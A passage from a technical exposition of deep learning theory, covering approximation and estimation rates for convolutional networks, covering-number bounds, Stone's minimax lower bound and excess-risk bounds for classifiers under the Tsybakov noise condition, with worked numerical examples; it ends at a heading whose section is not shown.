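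Radial functions provide a better argument. A radial function depends only on |x|, the distance of x from the origin. We can compute |x| by repeatedly combining two numbers a and b into √(a² + b²), so a radial function with bounded slope is a binary tree of Lipschitz functions. Mao, Shi and Zhou (2021), in *Theory of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks III*, proved that on the unit ball, sums of N neurons have a worst-case error of at least c_d N^(−1/(d−1)) for these functions, even if every neuron has its own activation function. A shallow network therefore needs on the order of ε^(−(d−1)) neurons for error ε, almost as many as for Lipschitz functions in general. The constant c_d is unspecified and could be small, but the exponential gap between shallow networks and matching trees does exist when r = 1.

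Depth may be unnecessary for other classes of functions. Poggio (2023), in *Foundations of Deep Learning*, reports Mhaskar's warning that shallow ReLU networks can approximate certain functions with error bounds independent of dimension. Poggio therefore also requires the approximation to be constructive, meaning that a procedure can build it from values of the target function.

### Radial functions and convolutional networks

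Mao and colleagues also gave an upper bound for convolutional networks. Like Zhou's, their network has one channel and a signal that grows with depth. It ends in a fully connected layer. The convolutional layers make 2N + 3 copies of the input, subtract a different threshold from each copy and apply the ReLU. Weighted sums of the results are piecewise linear approximations to x₁², x₂² and so on, which add up to |x|². The final layer approximates the remaining function of one variable.

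For radial functions with slope at most 1, the error is at most 3√(1 + 4d) N^(−1/2), and the network has at most (14d + 2)N + 22d + s + 1 free weights, where s + 1 is the filter width. For fixed d, the number of weights that guarantees an error of at most ε is therefore of order ε^(−2). For ε = 0.1, these bounds give about 3.4 million weights when d = 8 and 31 billion when d = 784. The exponent is 2, even though the final function has only one variable, because the network computes |x|² instead of |x|, and even |x| is infinitely steep at zero as a function of |x|².

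They call this the first rigorous proof that deep convolutional networks are superior for functions with special structure, meaning superior to shallow networks. The paper notes that deep fully connected networks reach the same rate, though with a worse dependence on d in the constant.

The same paper has a bound for learning from n noisy examples, when the target is a polynomial followed by a function of one variable with smoothness r ≤ 1. The expected squared error of an empirical risk minimiser with bounded weights is at most a constant times the larger of

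N^(−2r) and N²/n.

Depth is proportional to N, so the bound falls and then rises as the network gets deeper. With r = 1 and n = 10,000, it is, up to a constant factor, 0.04 at N = 5, 0.01 at N = 10 and 0.25 at N = 50. Mao and colleagues take this to confirm a trade-off that practitioners observe. But an upper bound can rise when the true error does not. This bound is also fairly loose, since at the best N it gives n^(−1/2) for r = 1, while the classical rate for a Lipschitz function of one variable is n^(−2/3).

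Image labels are not radial. A radial function depends only on |x|², the sum of the squared pixel values, so rearranging the pixels would never change the label. Mao and colleagues suggest applications in statistical physics, earthquake warning and three-dimensional point clouds, among others. Their wider class allows any polynomial of degree q in place of |x|², but the number of weights in the bound then grows like d^q. For d = 784 and q = 10, the bound requires more than 10²² weights.

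### Locality and weight sharing

The tree count assumes no weight sharing, because all d − 1 constituents may differ. If the constituents on each level are identical, as in a convolutional layer, the network stores the weights of only one per level. For eight variables, this reduces the stored weights from those of 700 neurons to those of 300. For 1,024 variables, it reduces them from those of about 100,000 neurons to those of 1,000. This factor of 100 is minor compared with the bound of 10^1,024 for a shallow network. Poggio and colleagues therefore attribute the exponential advantage of convolutional networks to "not weight sharing but locality at each level of the hierarchy".

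They tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories. Two networks had the same four convolutional layers, with 3 by 3 filters and a stride of two, except that one used separate filter weights at every position. Both clearly outperformed fully connected networks with two and five layers. The experiment supports the emphasis on locality, but it compares trained networks, so the advantage may come as much from easier training or lower estimation error as from better approximation.

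Locality also makes the order of the pixels matter, although the order did not matter for Hölder balls. If we scramble the pixels of every image in the same way, a tree that pairs neighbouring pixels becomes one that pairs distant pixels, and a network with short filters no longer contains the tree's graph.

Bao, Li and colleagues, in *Approximation Analysis of Convolutional Neural Networks*, build weight sharing into the target. They cut the d inputs into blocks of length b, apply the same function g to every block, and combine the d/b results with another function H. They also assume that a shallow network needs on the order of d^a ε^(−β) neurons for the whole target, with the same formula for g and H in terms of their own numbers of inputs. This assumption already excludes exponential growth in d. Up to constants, the numbers of weights are

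d^(a+1) ε^(−β) for the shallow network, and
[b^(a+1) + (d/b)^(a+1)] ε^(−β) for the convolutional one.

For d = 784, b = 28, a = 2 and β = 1, the shallow network needs about 482 million/ε weights. A deep network with the same local connections as the convolutional network, but a separate copy of g for every block, would need about 637,000/ε. The convolutional network needs about 44,000/ε. Locality reduces the number of weights by a factor of about 760, and sharing reduces it by a further factor of about 15. This agrees with Poggio and colleagues that locality matters more than sharing.

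With more levels of blocks, the convolutional count grows only like a power of ln d. Bao and colleagues conclude that deep convolutional networks are exponentially more efficient than fully connected ones, but their theorem compares two upper bounds, and its fully connected network has one hidden layer. For real images, they support their limit on the target's slope by arguing that human labels are stable under small changes to the pixels, but they assume the block structure without argument.

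### Images on a low-dimensional surface

Photographs of one object that differ only in angle and brightness form a two-dimensional surface in the space of all images, however many pixels they have. Such a surface is a manifold, and its intrinsic dimension m is the number of coordinates needed to specify a position on it. The assumption that inputs lie on a low-dimensional manifold concerns only the inputs, so it can hold whether or not the labels are compositional.

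Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Besov Function Approximation and Binary Classification on Low-Dimensional Manifolds*, study targets with smoothness r on a manifold. They prove that a convolutional residual network can reach a uniform error of ε with on the order of

ε^(−m/r)

residual blocks, so m replaces d in the exponent. The proof covers the manifold with small balls and projects the piece inside each ball onto a flat m-dimensional space. There, a sum of standard bump-shaped functions called splines approximates the target. Other parts of the network measure the distance from x to the centre of each ball and switch off the approximations for balls that do not contain x. The residual blocks then add up the remaining terms one after another.

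The network's size still depends on the number of pixels, d. Each block in the construction has at least on the order of d layers and d channels, and therefore at least on the order of d³ weights, or about 480 million for a 784-pixel image. The size also depends on the manifold's curvature, because the balls must have a radius below half the manifold's reach, the distance within which every point has a unique nearest point on the manifold. Halving the reach can multiply the number of balls by 2^m.

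For classification, Liu and colleagues use the logistic loss, ln(1 + exp(−Y f(X))), a smooth substitute for counting wrong labels. If the probability of the label 1 has smoothness r on the manifold, the excess logistic risk of the empirical risk minimiser is at most of order

n^(−r/(2r + 2 max(r, m))),

apart from a power of ln n. The pixel count d affects only the constant.

Liu and colleagues do not measure m for any set of images, but cite the common belief that local regularities, symmetries and repeated patterns make it small. One can estimate m from the distances between images. On an m-dimensional surface, the number of examples within a distance t of a given example grows like t^m, so when m is large, the nearest neighbours are all about equally far away. Levina and Bickel's estimator averages ln(T_k/T_j) over the first k − 1 of the k nearest neighbours, where T_j is the distance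 to the jth nearest, and takes the reciprocal. Distances of 9, 9.5 and 10, for example, give an estimate of about 13.

Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, applied this estimator to standard image collections. Depending on k, they estimated a dimension of roughly 7 to 13 for MNIST, whose handwritten digits have 784 pixels each, and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, whose photographs have 150,528 pixel values at the usual size. Such estimates tend to be too low when the true dimension is high, because even the nearest neighbours are then far apart.

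These dimensions are much smaller than the number of pixels, but still too large for the theorem to be practical for Lipschitz targets. With r = 1 and ε = 0.1, the network needs between 10⁷ and 10¹³ blocks for the digits and at least 10²⁶ for ImageNet. With m = 26, halving the bound on excess risk takes about 2⁵⁴ times as many examples, ignoring the logarithm. If r were also 26, it would take only sixteen times as many. Low intrinsic dimension therefore helps much only if the labels also vary smoothly along the surface. The distance estimates contain no information about labels.

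The theorem also assumes that every image lies exactly on the manifold, but camera noise alone would prevent this. Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position: A Theory of Deep Learning Must Include Compositional Sparsity*, add that real data manifolds are often less regular than textbook examples, and that it is still unclear whether an algorithm can efficiently find good coordinates on them.

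### Are image labels compositional?

Objects consist of parts and parts consist of edges, so recognising objects is plausibly a hierarchical computation. Mhaskar, Liao and Poggio argued more formally that the scalability and shift invariance of natural signals require compositional algorithms. But shift invariance alone is not enough, because averaging any function over shifts makes it invariant without usually giving it a useful tree structure.

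The more recent argument is much more general. A function is compositionally sparse if it is a composition of at most polynomially many constituents, each depending on a small fixed number of variables. Danhofer and colleagues prove that every function a computer can evaluate in polynomial time is compositionally sparse. They translate the program into a circuit of logic gates, which serve as the constituents. The number of gates is polynomial in the length of the input, and each gate has a bounded number of inputs. So if a polynomial-time program can label images correctly, the labels are compositionally sparse. Poggio had earlier argued that polynomial-time computability and compositional sparsity are equivalent for computable functions whose first derivatives are Lipschitz, and that the equivalence fails without this smoothness.

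This generality is also the argument's main weakness. Encryption functions are compositionally sparse too, because they are fast to compute. Danhofer and colleagues point out that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn all polynomial-size circuits from examples. Compositional sparsity therefore cannot by itself explain why networks learn to classify images. Poggio and colleagues had warned in 2016 that generic compositionality does not guarantee good approximation by deep networks. Narrower classes, such as the hierarchical max-pooling model for images, make more specific assumptions.

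The number of levels is another difficulty. Huang, Rosasco and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks*, measure a network's size by multiplying one factor per layer, roughly the square root of the sum of that layer's squared weights. Their bounds hold for networks of any width, including those with more weights than examples. For a binary tree with r = 1, the error is at most of order K^(−1/(6 log₂ d)), where K is the limit on the product and log₂ d is the number of levels.

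With d = 8, an error of 0.1 requires a K of about 10¹⁸, ignoring constants, compared with 10³⁷ for Lipschitz functions in general. The network has 13 layers of weights, so K grows by an average factor of only about 24 per layer. With d = 1,024, the two values of K are 10⁶⁰ and 10^11,777. The tree structure clearly helps, but the exponent, 6 log₂ d, is six times the number of levels. Huang and colleagues cite the theorem about computable functions as evidence that their results apply broadly, but a long computation can produce a graph with very many levels. For a graph with 1,000 levels and otherwise similar constituents, the same formula gives a K of 10^6,000. Constituents with smoothness below 1 make the bound worse, because their smoothness values multiply along a path through the graph.

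A convolutional layer may also have dozens of channels, while each constituent in the tree outputs a single number. Poggio and colleagues show that a shallow network needs no more hidden neurons for several outputs than for one. But if every constituent outputs 16 numbers, the next one has 32 inputs instead of two, and the bound on the neurons it needs rises from ε^(−2/r) to ε^(−32/r). They expect most of the channels to be redundant and predict that the weight matrices between layers have low rank.

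The empirical evidence on compositionality is indirect. Besides the CIFAR-10 experiment, Poggio cites the finding that trained networks keep working after engineers delete a large share of their weights, as we would expect if the target had a sparse graph. But this is evidence about trained networks, not about the labels, and a network could have surplus weights for other reasons. Even if the labels are compositional, the same function can have many sparse graphs, and Danhofer and colleagues regard it as an open question which, if any, a trained network finds.

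## From an approximation bound to an estimation bound

In regression, we know the target f₀ only through n noisy examples. Yang and colleagues proved a learning guarantee for convolutional networks in this setting in the standard way. They started from an approximation bound, measured the size of the network class, and chose the depth that balances approximation error against that size.

Their networks are the six-channel ones that reach a uniform error of order L^(−r/d) on a Hölder ball of smoothness r < (d + 3)/2. The estimator minimises the average squared loss on the training examples over all such networks of depth L for which the product of the layer sizes and the output weights is at most M. The examples are independent, and the labels can be unbounded as long as extreme labels are about as rare as under a normal distribution.

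### The inequality

Let f_fit be this minimiser with its output cut off at B and −B, where B is a constant times ln n. Once B exceeds the largest value of |f₀|, the cut-off can only move a prediction closer to the truth. Then

E‖f_fit − f₀‖² ≤ c(ln n)² ln(N + 1)/n + 2 min ‖f − f₀‖²,

where the minimum runs over all networks f in the class and c does not depend on n. Yang and colleagues take this inequality from earlier work by Kohler and Langer.

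The left-hand side is the mean-square error between the fitted network and the target, averaged over draws of the n examples. For squared loss, this is the expected excess risk. The last term, twice the squared approximation error, is the only one to which approximation theory applies.

The remaining term bounds the estimation error. N is a covering number, the number of balls of radius 1/(nB) needed to cover the class. The distance between two networks is their average difference on n input points, and N is computed for the n points that require the most balls. The factor (ln n)² comes from the cut-off B, which has to grow with n because the labels are unbounded.

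A short calculation explains the logarithm of N and the division by n. It is simplest when f₀ belongs to the class. If a fixed network f has mean-square error e, its training loss exceeds that of f₀ by e on average. The random fluctuation in this difference is only of order √(e/n), because the two losses nearly agree when f is close to f₀. For f to fit the examples better than f₀ does, the fluctuation must cancel all of e, which happens with probability about exp(−c′ne) for some constant c′. In a class of N networks, the probability that any network with error above e fits the examples better than f₀ is therefore at most about N exp(−c′ne). This is small once e exceeds a constant times ln(N)/n. For an infinite class, the argument uses the centres of the covering balls as a finite substitute.

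The general bound on excess risk in terms of Δ, the largest gap between true and training loss, would give a slower rate, because this gap is typically of order 1/√n even for a single fixed network.

### From weights to a covering number

To bound N, we need to know how much a network's output can change when its weights change slightly. Yang and colleagues first move scale factors between the ReLU layers, as in their approximation proof, until every hidden layer has a size of at most 1. The absolute values of the output weights then add up to at most M.

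With filters of width s and J channels, each hidden unit adds up sJ weighted inputs and a bias. No input exceeds 1, so changing every weight and bias by at most δ changes the unit's output by at most (sJ + 1)δ. Later hidden layers do not magnify this change, because their size is at most 1, so after L layers the changes add up to at most L(sJ + 1)δ. The output step multiplies this by at most M and adds at most dJδ through its own weights, which gives a total of at most 3dJLMδ.

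For an accuracy of ε, we therefore set δ = ε/(3dJLM). Every weight lies between −M and M, so about M/δ values spaced 2δ apart come within δ of any possible weight. With W weights, this gives (M/δ)^W networks, and

ln N(ε) ≤ W ln(3dJLM²/ε).

The number of weights multiplies the bound, while their size appears only inside the logarithm. Large weights therefore have little effect on the bound unless their size grows exponentially with depth. If each layer can have size 2, for example, M can be as large as 2^L. Then ln M is proportional to L, and the bound on ln N grows like L² instead of L ln L.

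For d = 10, r = 1, s = 3, J = 6 and ε = 0.01, the approximation theorem requires M to be of order L^1.55. The table compares the two cases, ignoring the constant in front of L^1.55.

| Depth | Contribution of each weight to ln N if M = L^1.55 | Contribution if M = 2^L |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29 | 153 |
| 1,000 | 38 | 1,403 |

The extra factor of L would worsen the learning rate. If the estimation error is about L²/n and the squared approximation error is L^(−2r/d), choosing L to minimize their sum gives a bound of order n^(−r/(r+d)). For d = 10 and r = 1, halving this bound takes 2,048 times as many examples, compared with 64 times when the estimation error is about L/n.

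Limiting each weight separately does not remove the factor. *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function* (Schmidt-Hieber, 2017) limits every weight to at most 1 in absolute value, and its covering bound still contains a factor of L. This does little harm there because the networks have depth of order ln n, so the bound worsens only by a logarithmic factor.

Nor is the factor an artefact of the proof. Ou and Bölcskei (2024), in *Covering Numbers for Deep ReLU Networks with Applications to Function Approximation*, found matching upper and lower bounds for fully connected networks. If the width H and the depth L are both at least 60 and no weight exceeds A ≥ 1 in absolute value, then ln N lies between constant multiples of

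H²L[L ln(H + 1) + L ln A + ln(1/ε)].

The number of weights is of order H²L. The term L ln(H + 1) remains even when A = 1, because a neuron that sums H inputs can magnify a signal by a factor of H. Yang and colleagues avoid this growth by limiting the product of the layer sizes.

The additional capacity is harmful only if it is not used in the approximation bound. It is used in the bounds for very deep networks that pack many digits into each weight. For Lipschitz functions of one variable, Ou and Bölcskei used their sharper bounds to remove a factor of (ln n)⁶ from the best previous rate for deep networks.

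### Choosing the depth

For fixed d, s and J, the number of weights is proportional to the depth. If M grows no faster than a power of n, each weight contributes on the order of ln n to the covering bound. Up to constants, the inequality becomes

E‖f_fit − f₀‖² ≤ L(ln n)³/n + L^(−2r/d).

The first term rises with depth and the second falls. They are equal when

L = (n/(ln n)³)^(d/(2r+d)),

and the expected squared error is then at most a constant times

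((ln n)³/n)^(2r/(2r+d)).

This is the regression theorem of Yang and colleagues. Apart from the logarithm, the rate is n^(−2r/(2r+d)), the same as in the toy model with approximation error k^(−2r/d) and estimation error k/n.

The logarithm noticeably loosens the error bound at realistic sample sizes. For a million examples with d = 10 and r = 1, the formula gives a depth of about 140 and an error bound of 0.37, ignoring constants. Without the logarithm, the bound would be 0.1.

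The guaranteed rate stops improving with smoothness once r exceeds (d + 3)/2. Beyond that point it stays at n^(−(d + 3)/(2d + 3)), up to logarithmic factors. For d = 10 and r = 20, this is about n^(−0.57), while the best possible rate is n^(−0.8). Yang and colleagues attribute the restriction to their approximation proof, not to the architecture.

The constants make the theorem uninformative for real images. For a 784-pixel image and filters of width three, even a network that reproduces a single neuron has 49,302 weights, including the output weights, and an M of about 3^393. With 60,000 examples, the bound on ln N is about 44 million. Dividing by n gives more than 700, before multiplying by c(ln n)². By comparison, if the target takes values between −1 and 1, a predictor that always outputs zero has a squared error of at most 1.

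### Stone's lower bound

Better constants would help, but a better exponent is impossible for the Hölder ball as a whole. The statistician Charles Stone proved in 1982 that for every method of turning n examples into a predictor, some target in the ball leads to an expected squared error of at least a constant times

n^(−2r/(2r+d)).

The minimax rate therefore has this exponent, and the convolutional networks attain it up to logarithms.

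Schmidt-Hieber proves this kind of bound using the targets from the VC-dimension argument, which have either a bump of height about m^(−r) or nothing in each of m^d cells. If the cells contain too few examples to reveal the bumps, any method will get a substantial share of the cells wrong, so its squared error will be of order m^(−2r). Schmidt-Hieber makes this rigorous by choosing a large collection of bump patterns, any two of which differ in at least an eighth of the cells, and showing that no method can reliably tell them apart.

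Suppose d = 10, r = 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. With 4,096 examples, setting m = 2 gives 1,024 cells with four examples each on average. A bump with slope at most 1 that is zero at the edges of its cell can rise to at most ¼. The average of four labels has a standard deviation of ½, so we cannot reliably tell whether the bump is there.

If we halve the width of the cells, the bumps are half as high, and missing them adds a quarter as much squared error. The number of cells rises to about a million. We need 16 examples in each cell to detect the smaller bumps as reliably as before, or about 16.8 million in total. So dividing the squared error by four takes 4,096 times as many examples, and halving it takes 64 times as many. In general, the number of examples is m^(2r+d).

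Halving the squared error requires multiplying the sample size by the same factors as in the toy model, including 2^393 for a Lipschitz target on a 784-pixel image, but this result no longer depends on the toy model's simplifications. No architecture or training method can guarantee a better exponent if all we know about the target is that its slope is bounded.

The lower bound assumes that the inputs are spread over the whole cube. Schmidt-Hieber's proof requires their probability density to lie between two positive constants. Photographs fill only a tiny part of the cube, so Stone's bound does not imply that learning to label them takes an astronomical number of examples. The upper bound for convolutional networks holds for every input distribution, because it starts from a uniform approximation error.

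Schmidt-Hieber also uses Stone's bound to prove a result about approximation. If networks with very few non-zero weights could approximate every function in the ball, fitting them to data would beat the minimax rate, which is impossible. For networks whose weights are at most 1 in absolute value, an error of ε therefore requires at least on the order of

ε^(−d/r)/(L ln(1/ε))

non-zero weights. If the depth is proportional to the number of weights, this is ε^(−d/(2r)) up to logarithms, which is the limit Yarotsky obtained from the VC dimension.

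### What the approximation theorem did not provide

The approximation theorem contributed only the term L^(−2r/d) to the estimation bound. The bound also relied on independent examples, a class of limited capacity, a depth suited to both n and r, and a network that minimises the training loss exactly.

Independence matters because repeated or closely related examples carry less information. Kengne and Wade (2025), in *A general framework for deep learning*, study sequences of examples whose dependence fades as the distance between them in the sequence grows. In their rate, an effective number of examples replaces n. For some kinds of dependence, this number is n or n divided by a power of ln n. When the dependence fades more slowly, the effective number can be n^(ϱ/(ϱ+1)), where a larger ϱ means faster fading. With ϱ = 1, a million examples count as a thousand independent ones.

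The limits on L and M keep the capacity under control. Without either limit, the covering bound would be infinite.

The best depth depends on r, which we do not know in practice. Suppose d = 10 and n is a million, and ignore constants and logarithms. If r = 5, the best depth is 1,000 and the two error terms add up to 0.002. Someone who assumes only that r = 1 would choose a depth of 100,000 and get a bound of 0.1, which is fifty times as large. Assuming r = 5 when r is actually 1 raises the bound much less in this example, from 0.2 at the best depth to 0.25 at a depth of 1,000.

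One way to avoid choosing the size in advance is to start with a large network and add a penalty to the training loss for every weight that is not close to zero. Kengne and Wade review several results in which such estimators reach the minimax rate, up to logarithms, without knowing r. They also prove bounds for penalised estimators when the examples are dependent. But these estimators must minimise the penalised loss exactly, which may be no easier than minimising the original loss.

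Exact minimisation is the hardest requirement to justify, because training may not achieve it. Schmidt-Hieber measures the failure by the expected gap between the training loss of the fitted network and the smallest training loss in the class. Let T be an estimation term of order sL ln(n)/n, where s is the number of non-zero weights. Up to constants inside T, he proves that

¼ gap − T ≤ E‖f_fit − f₀‖² ≤ 4(squared approximation error + gap) + T.

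The upper bound shows that a small gap between the training loss and its minimum is harmless. Li and colleagues likewise require only that the training loss be within 1/n of its minimum. The lower bound shows that a network from a class of limited capacity cannot predict well if its training loss is far above the minimum. Schmidt-Hieber concludes that a fitted network reaches the minimax rate, up to logarithmic factors, if and only if it almost minimises the training loss.

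This conclusion depends on T being small. When a network has more non-zero weights than there are examples, T is so large that the lower bound is negative and gives no information. The theorem also does not bound the gap for any training algorithm, although later papers such as *On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network* (2025) analyse gradient descent directly.

### The same rate for other architectures

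Stone's rate was proved for fully connected networks before it was proved for convolutional ones. Schmidt-Hieber's networks have a depth of order ln n and on the order of n^(d/(2r+d)) ln n non-zero weights. Their layers may be so wide that the possible weights outnumber the examples, so fitting the networks includes finding which weights should be zero.

The convolutional residual networks of Oono and Suzuki need no such search, but depth is again a problem. If each of k residual blocks can produce a change as large as its input, the network can magnify a signal by a factor of 2^k, and the logarithm of this number adds a factor of k to the estimation error. Oono and Suzuki therefore shrink the weights inside the blocks and enlarge those in the final layer, which keeps the total magnification bounded for the same reason as in the six-channel networks. With about n^(d/(2r+d)) blocks, these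 networks reach Stone's rate up to logarithmic factors for every r > 0.

Lai and Sun (2026), in *Standard Transformers Achieve the Minimax Rate in Nonparametric Regression with C^(s,λ) Targets*, proved a similar result for transformers, the architecture behind large language models. A transformer splits its input into pieces called tokens. Attention layers pass information between tokens, and feedforward blocks process each token separately. With a probability that approaches 1 as n grows, the squared error is at most of order n^(−2r/(2r+d))(ln n)², where d is the total number of coordinates in all the tokens.

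In this construction, the number of attention weights stays fixed as n increases, and the feedforward blocks contain all of the about n^(d/(2r+d)) additional weights. The attention layers gather information from different tokens, and a growing feedforward block does most of the approximation. As in the convolutional proofs, the rate comes from techniques developed for fully connected networks. The number of weights also has to be chosen according to n and r, and Lai and Sun truncate the output at a level that depends on the unknown target.

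The table compares these guarantees for an empirical risk minimiser, or a close approximation to one. The last column gives the factor by which each bound exceeds n^(−2r/(2r+d)), ignoring constants.

| Network | Smoothness | What must suit n and r | Extra factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt-Hieber: sparse, fully connected | any r | number of non-zero weights | (ln n)³ |
| Oono and Suzuki: convolutional, residual | any r | number of blocks | a power of ln n |
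| Yang and colleagues: convolutional, six channels | r < (d + 3)/2 | depth | (ln n)^(6r/(2r+d)) |
| Lai and Sun: transformer | any r | number of feedforward weights | (ln n)² |
| Li and colleagues: fully connected, special activation | r ≤ 1 | width together with weight size or precision | none |

The last column lists upper bounds, so differences between its entries do not rank the architectures. Schmidt-Hieber thinks the logarithmic factors in his bound are likely an artefact of the proof.

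Much simpler methods reach the same rate. When r = 1, we can divide the cube into m^d cells and predict the average label in each cell. The squared error from treating the target as constant within a cell is of order m^(−2), and the error from noise is of order m^d/n. Choosing m = n^(1/(d+2)) gives a total error of order n^(−2/(2+d)), which is Stone's rate without a logarithmic factor. Attaining this rate therefore does not show that a convolutional network has any advantage over averaging the labels in each cell.

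Rates can distinguish between methods when the class of targets has more structure. Schmidt-Hieber's main theorem covers compositions of functions that each depend on few variables. For a binary tree of Lipschitz functions of two variables, fully connected networks reach a squared error of order n^(−1/2), up to logarithmic factors, for any number of inputs d. Halving the squared error then takes about four times as many examples, although the constants depend on d.

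Schmidt-Hieber compared networks with wavelet estimators, which represent the target as a weighted sum of fixed wave-like functions and estimate the weights from the data. He considered a target of the form h(x₁ + … + x_d), where h is a Lipschitz function of one variable. The network's error is of order n^(−2/3), up to logarithms. The wavelet estimators cannot do better than n^(−2/(2+d)), which is n^(−1/6) when d = 10.

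But fully connected networks have this advantage too. For compositions such as the binary tree, Schmidt-Hieber also proved a lower bound for all methods, with the same exponent as his upper bound. Fully connected networks reach that exponent, so convolutional networks cannot achieve a better one for these classes either.

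## Error rates for learned classifiers

A regression estimate is good if its values are close to the target's. A classifier outputs only a label, which can be wrong when the underlying estimate is close to the target and right when it is far off. Let p(x) be the probability that an input x has label 1 rather than −1, so that the average label is η(x) = 2p(x) − 1. The Bayes classifier is the sign of η, so it jumps between −1 and 1 wherever η crosses zero. A ReLU network is continuous, so its uniform error on such a function is at least 1, however large the network. The theorems on smooth targets can apply to p, but not to the Bayes classifier.

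### Only the sign counts

Choosing the opposite sign from the Bayes classifier at x adds |η(x)| to the risk at x. The excess risk is therefore the expected value of |η(X)|, with inputs where the two classifiers agree counted as zero.

Suppose p(x) = 0.51 for every input and a network estimates 0.49. The estimate is within 0.02 everywhere, but the resulting classifier disagrees with the Bayes classifier on every input. The excess risk is only 0.02 because the two labels are almost equally likely. Now suppose p(x) is always either 0.05 or 0.95, and the network estimates 0.45 and 0.55 respectively. The estimates are off by 0.4 everywhere, but the classifier agrees with the Bayes classifier on every input, so the excess risk is zero.

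A plug-in classifier estimates p and predicts 1 when the estimate is at least ½. Kohler, Krzyżak and Walter (2020), in *On the rate of convergence of image classifiers based on convolutional neural networks*, use a standard bound for such classifiers. If p̂ is the estimate,

excess risk ≤ 2E|p̂(X) − p(X)| ≤ 2√(mean-square error of p̂).

The first inequality holds because ½ lies between p̂ and p whenever the decision is wrong, so |η| = 2|p − ½| is at most 2|p̂ − p|. The bound is 0.04 in the first example, twice the true value, and 0.8 in the second, where the true value is zero. The square root also halves the exponent of any regression rate, so Stone's rate n^(−2r/(2r+d)) becomes n^(−r/(2r+d)).

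### Substitute losses

Plug-in classifiers avoid a computational problem. Finding the network with the fewest wrong training labels is NP-hard in general, so no efficient algorithm is known, and the count of wrong labels has no slope for gradient descent to follow. Practitioners therefore minimise a substitute, such as the logistic loss, ln(1 + exp(−Yf(X))), which Liu and colleagues used in their manifold theorem, or the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − Yf(X)). Both fall as Yf(X) rises, and Yf(X) is positive when the output has the right sign.

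A substitute loss is useful only if minimising it leads to outputs with the right signs. *Non-asymptotic Excess Risk Bounds for Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Shen, Jiao and colleagues, 2021) uses a condition called classification calibration, from earlier work by Bartlett and coauthors. A loss is classification-calibrated if, whenever p ≠ ½, the smallest expected loss among outputs that are zero or have the wrong sign is strictly larger than the smallest expected loss overall.

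When p = 0.9, an output v between −1 and 1 has an expected hinge loss of 0.9(1 − v) + 0.1(1 + v) = 1 − 0.8v. The best output is 1, with a loss of 0.2, and the best nonpositive output is 0, with a loss of 1. The gap is 0.8, which equals |η|. For the logistic loss, the best output is ln(p/(1 − p)) = ln 9, with a loss of 0.325. An output of 0 has a loss of 0.693, so the gap is 0.368.

With the hinge loss, the gap equals |η| for every p, and

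excess classification risk ≤ excess hinge risk.

The logistic gap is only about η²/2 when η is small. At p = 0.51, a wrong sign adds 0.02 to the classification risk but only 0.0002 to the logistic risk. The inequality therefore needs a square root:

excess classification risk ≤ √(2 × excess logistic risk).

Zhang, Shi and Zhou (2025), in *Optimal Convergence Rates of Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, note that no exponent above ½ works for all distributions.

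### The Tsybakov noise exponent

Better rates are possible if few inputs are ambiguous. The Tsybakov condition with exponent q requires that, for some constant c and every t > 0,

P(|η(X)| ≤ t) ≤ ct^q.

The condition always holds for q = 0. If X is uniform on [0, 1] and η(x) = 2x − 1, the probability is t, so q = 1. If η(x) = (2x − 1)³, η is flat where it crosses zero, so more inputs are ambiguous and q is only ⅓. If q = ∞, |η| is above some positive τ for almost all inputs.

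The condition reduces the effect of approximation error on the excess risk. If f is within ε of η everywhere, its sign can be wrong only where |η| ≤ ε. Under the condition, these inputs have probability at most cε^q. Since a wrong sign on any of them contributes at most ε, the excess risk is at most cε^(q+1).

Assuming a large q also restricts where the inputs can lie. Suppose the inputs have a density bounded away from zero on the whole cube, and η changes sign and has bounded slope. The inputs with |η| ≤ t then include a band around the boundary whose thickness is proportional to t, so q cannot exceed 1. A larger q requires inputs to become rare near the boundary, and q = ∞ requires a gap around it that contains no inputs. If η has slope at most B, that gap is at least 2τ/B wide.

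### The rate for the hinge loss

Yang and colleagues proved a classification theorem for the same six-channel networks they used for regression, with the output cut off at −1 and 1. If p has smoothness r < (d + 3)/2 and the noise exponent is q, the network that minimises the hinge loss on the training examples has an expected excess risk of at most order

n^(−(q+1)r/((q+2)r+d)),

up to logarithmic factors.

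In the approximation half of the proof, a network first approximates η to within ε, which is of order L^(−r/d). A steep ramp, rising from −1 to 1 as its input goes from −ε to ε, then approximates the jump in the sign function. Wherever |η| > 2ε, the output is exactly the sign of η. Elsewhere it may be off by as much as 2, but the excess hinge risk weights this error by |η|, which is at most 2ε there. Since this region has probability at most c(2ε)^q, the excess risk is at most 4ε · c(2ε)^q, again of order ε^(q+1). The ramp has slope 1/ε, so the limit on the weights must rise by a factor of about L^(r/d), but this affects the covering-number bound only through a logarithm.

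The estimation error is of order (L/n)^((q+1)/(q+2)), up to logarithms. For q = 0 this is the square root of L/n, and it approaches L/n as q grows. When ambiguous inputs are rare, a classifier with low excess risk seldom disagrees with the Bayes classifier, so the difference between their training losses fluctuates less.

For q = 0, the exponent is r/(2r + d), the same as for a plug-in classifier built from an optimal regression estimate. As q grows, the exponent tends to 1. The table covers the case r = 1 and gives the factor by which the number of examples must grow to halve the bound, ignoring logarithms.

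| q | Exponent, d = 10 | Factor, d = 10 | Exponent, d = 784 | Factor, d = 784 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/12 | 4,096 | 1/786 | 2^786 |
| 1 | 2/13 | 91 | 2/787 | about 2^394 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 4 | 11/796 | about 2^72 |
| 1,000 | 1001/1012 | 2.0 | 1001/1786 | 3.4 |
| ∞ | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

For inputs spread over the whole cube, the row q = 1 is the best possible case. The noise condition can therefore make the bound useful for a 784-pixel image only if real images mostly avoid the region between the classes.

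Audibert and Tsybakov proved a lower bound with the same exponent in 2007, so the rate is minimax up to logarithmic factors. Their lower bound allows the density of the inputs to be zero in places. If the density must stay above a positive constant, a different estimator reaches the exponent (q + 1)r/(2r + d), as Zhang and colleagues report. With d = 784 and r = q = 1, the exponent rises from 2/787 to 2/786.

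### Why the logistic loss needs another condition

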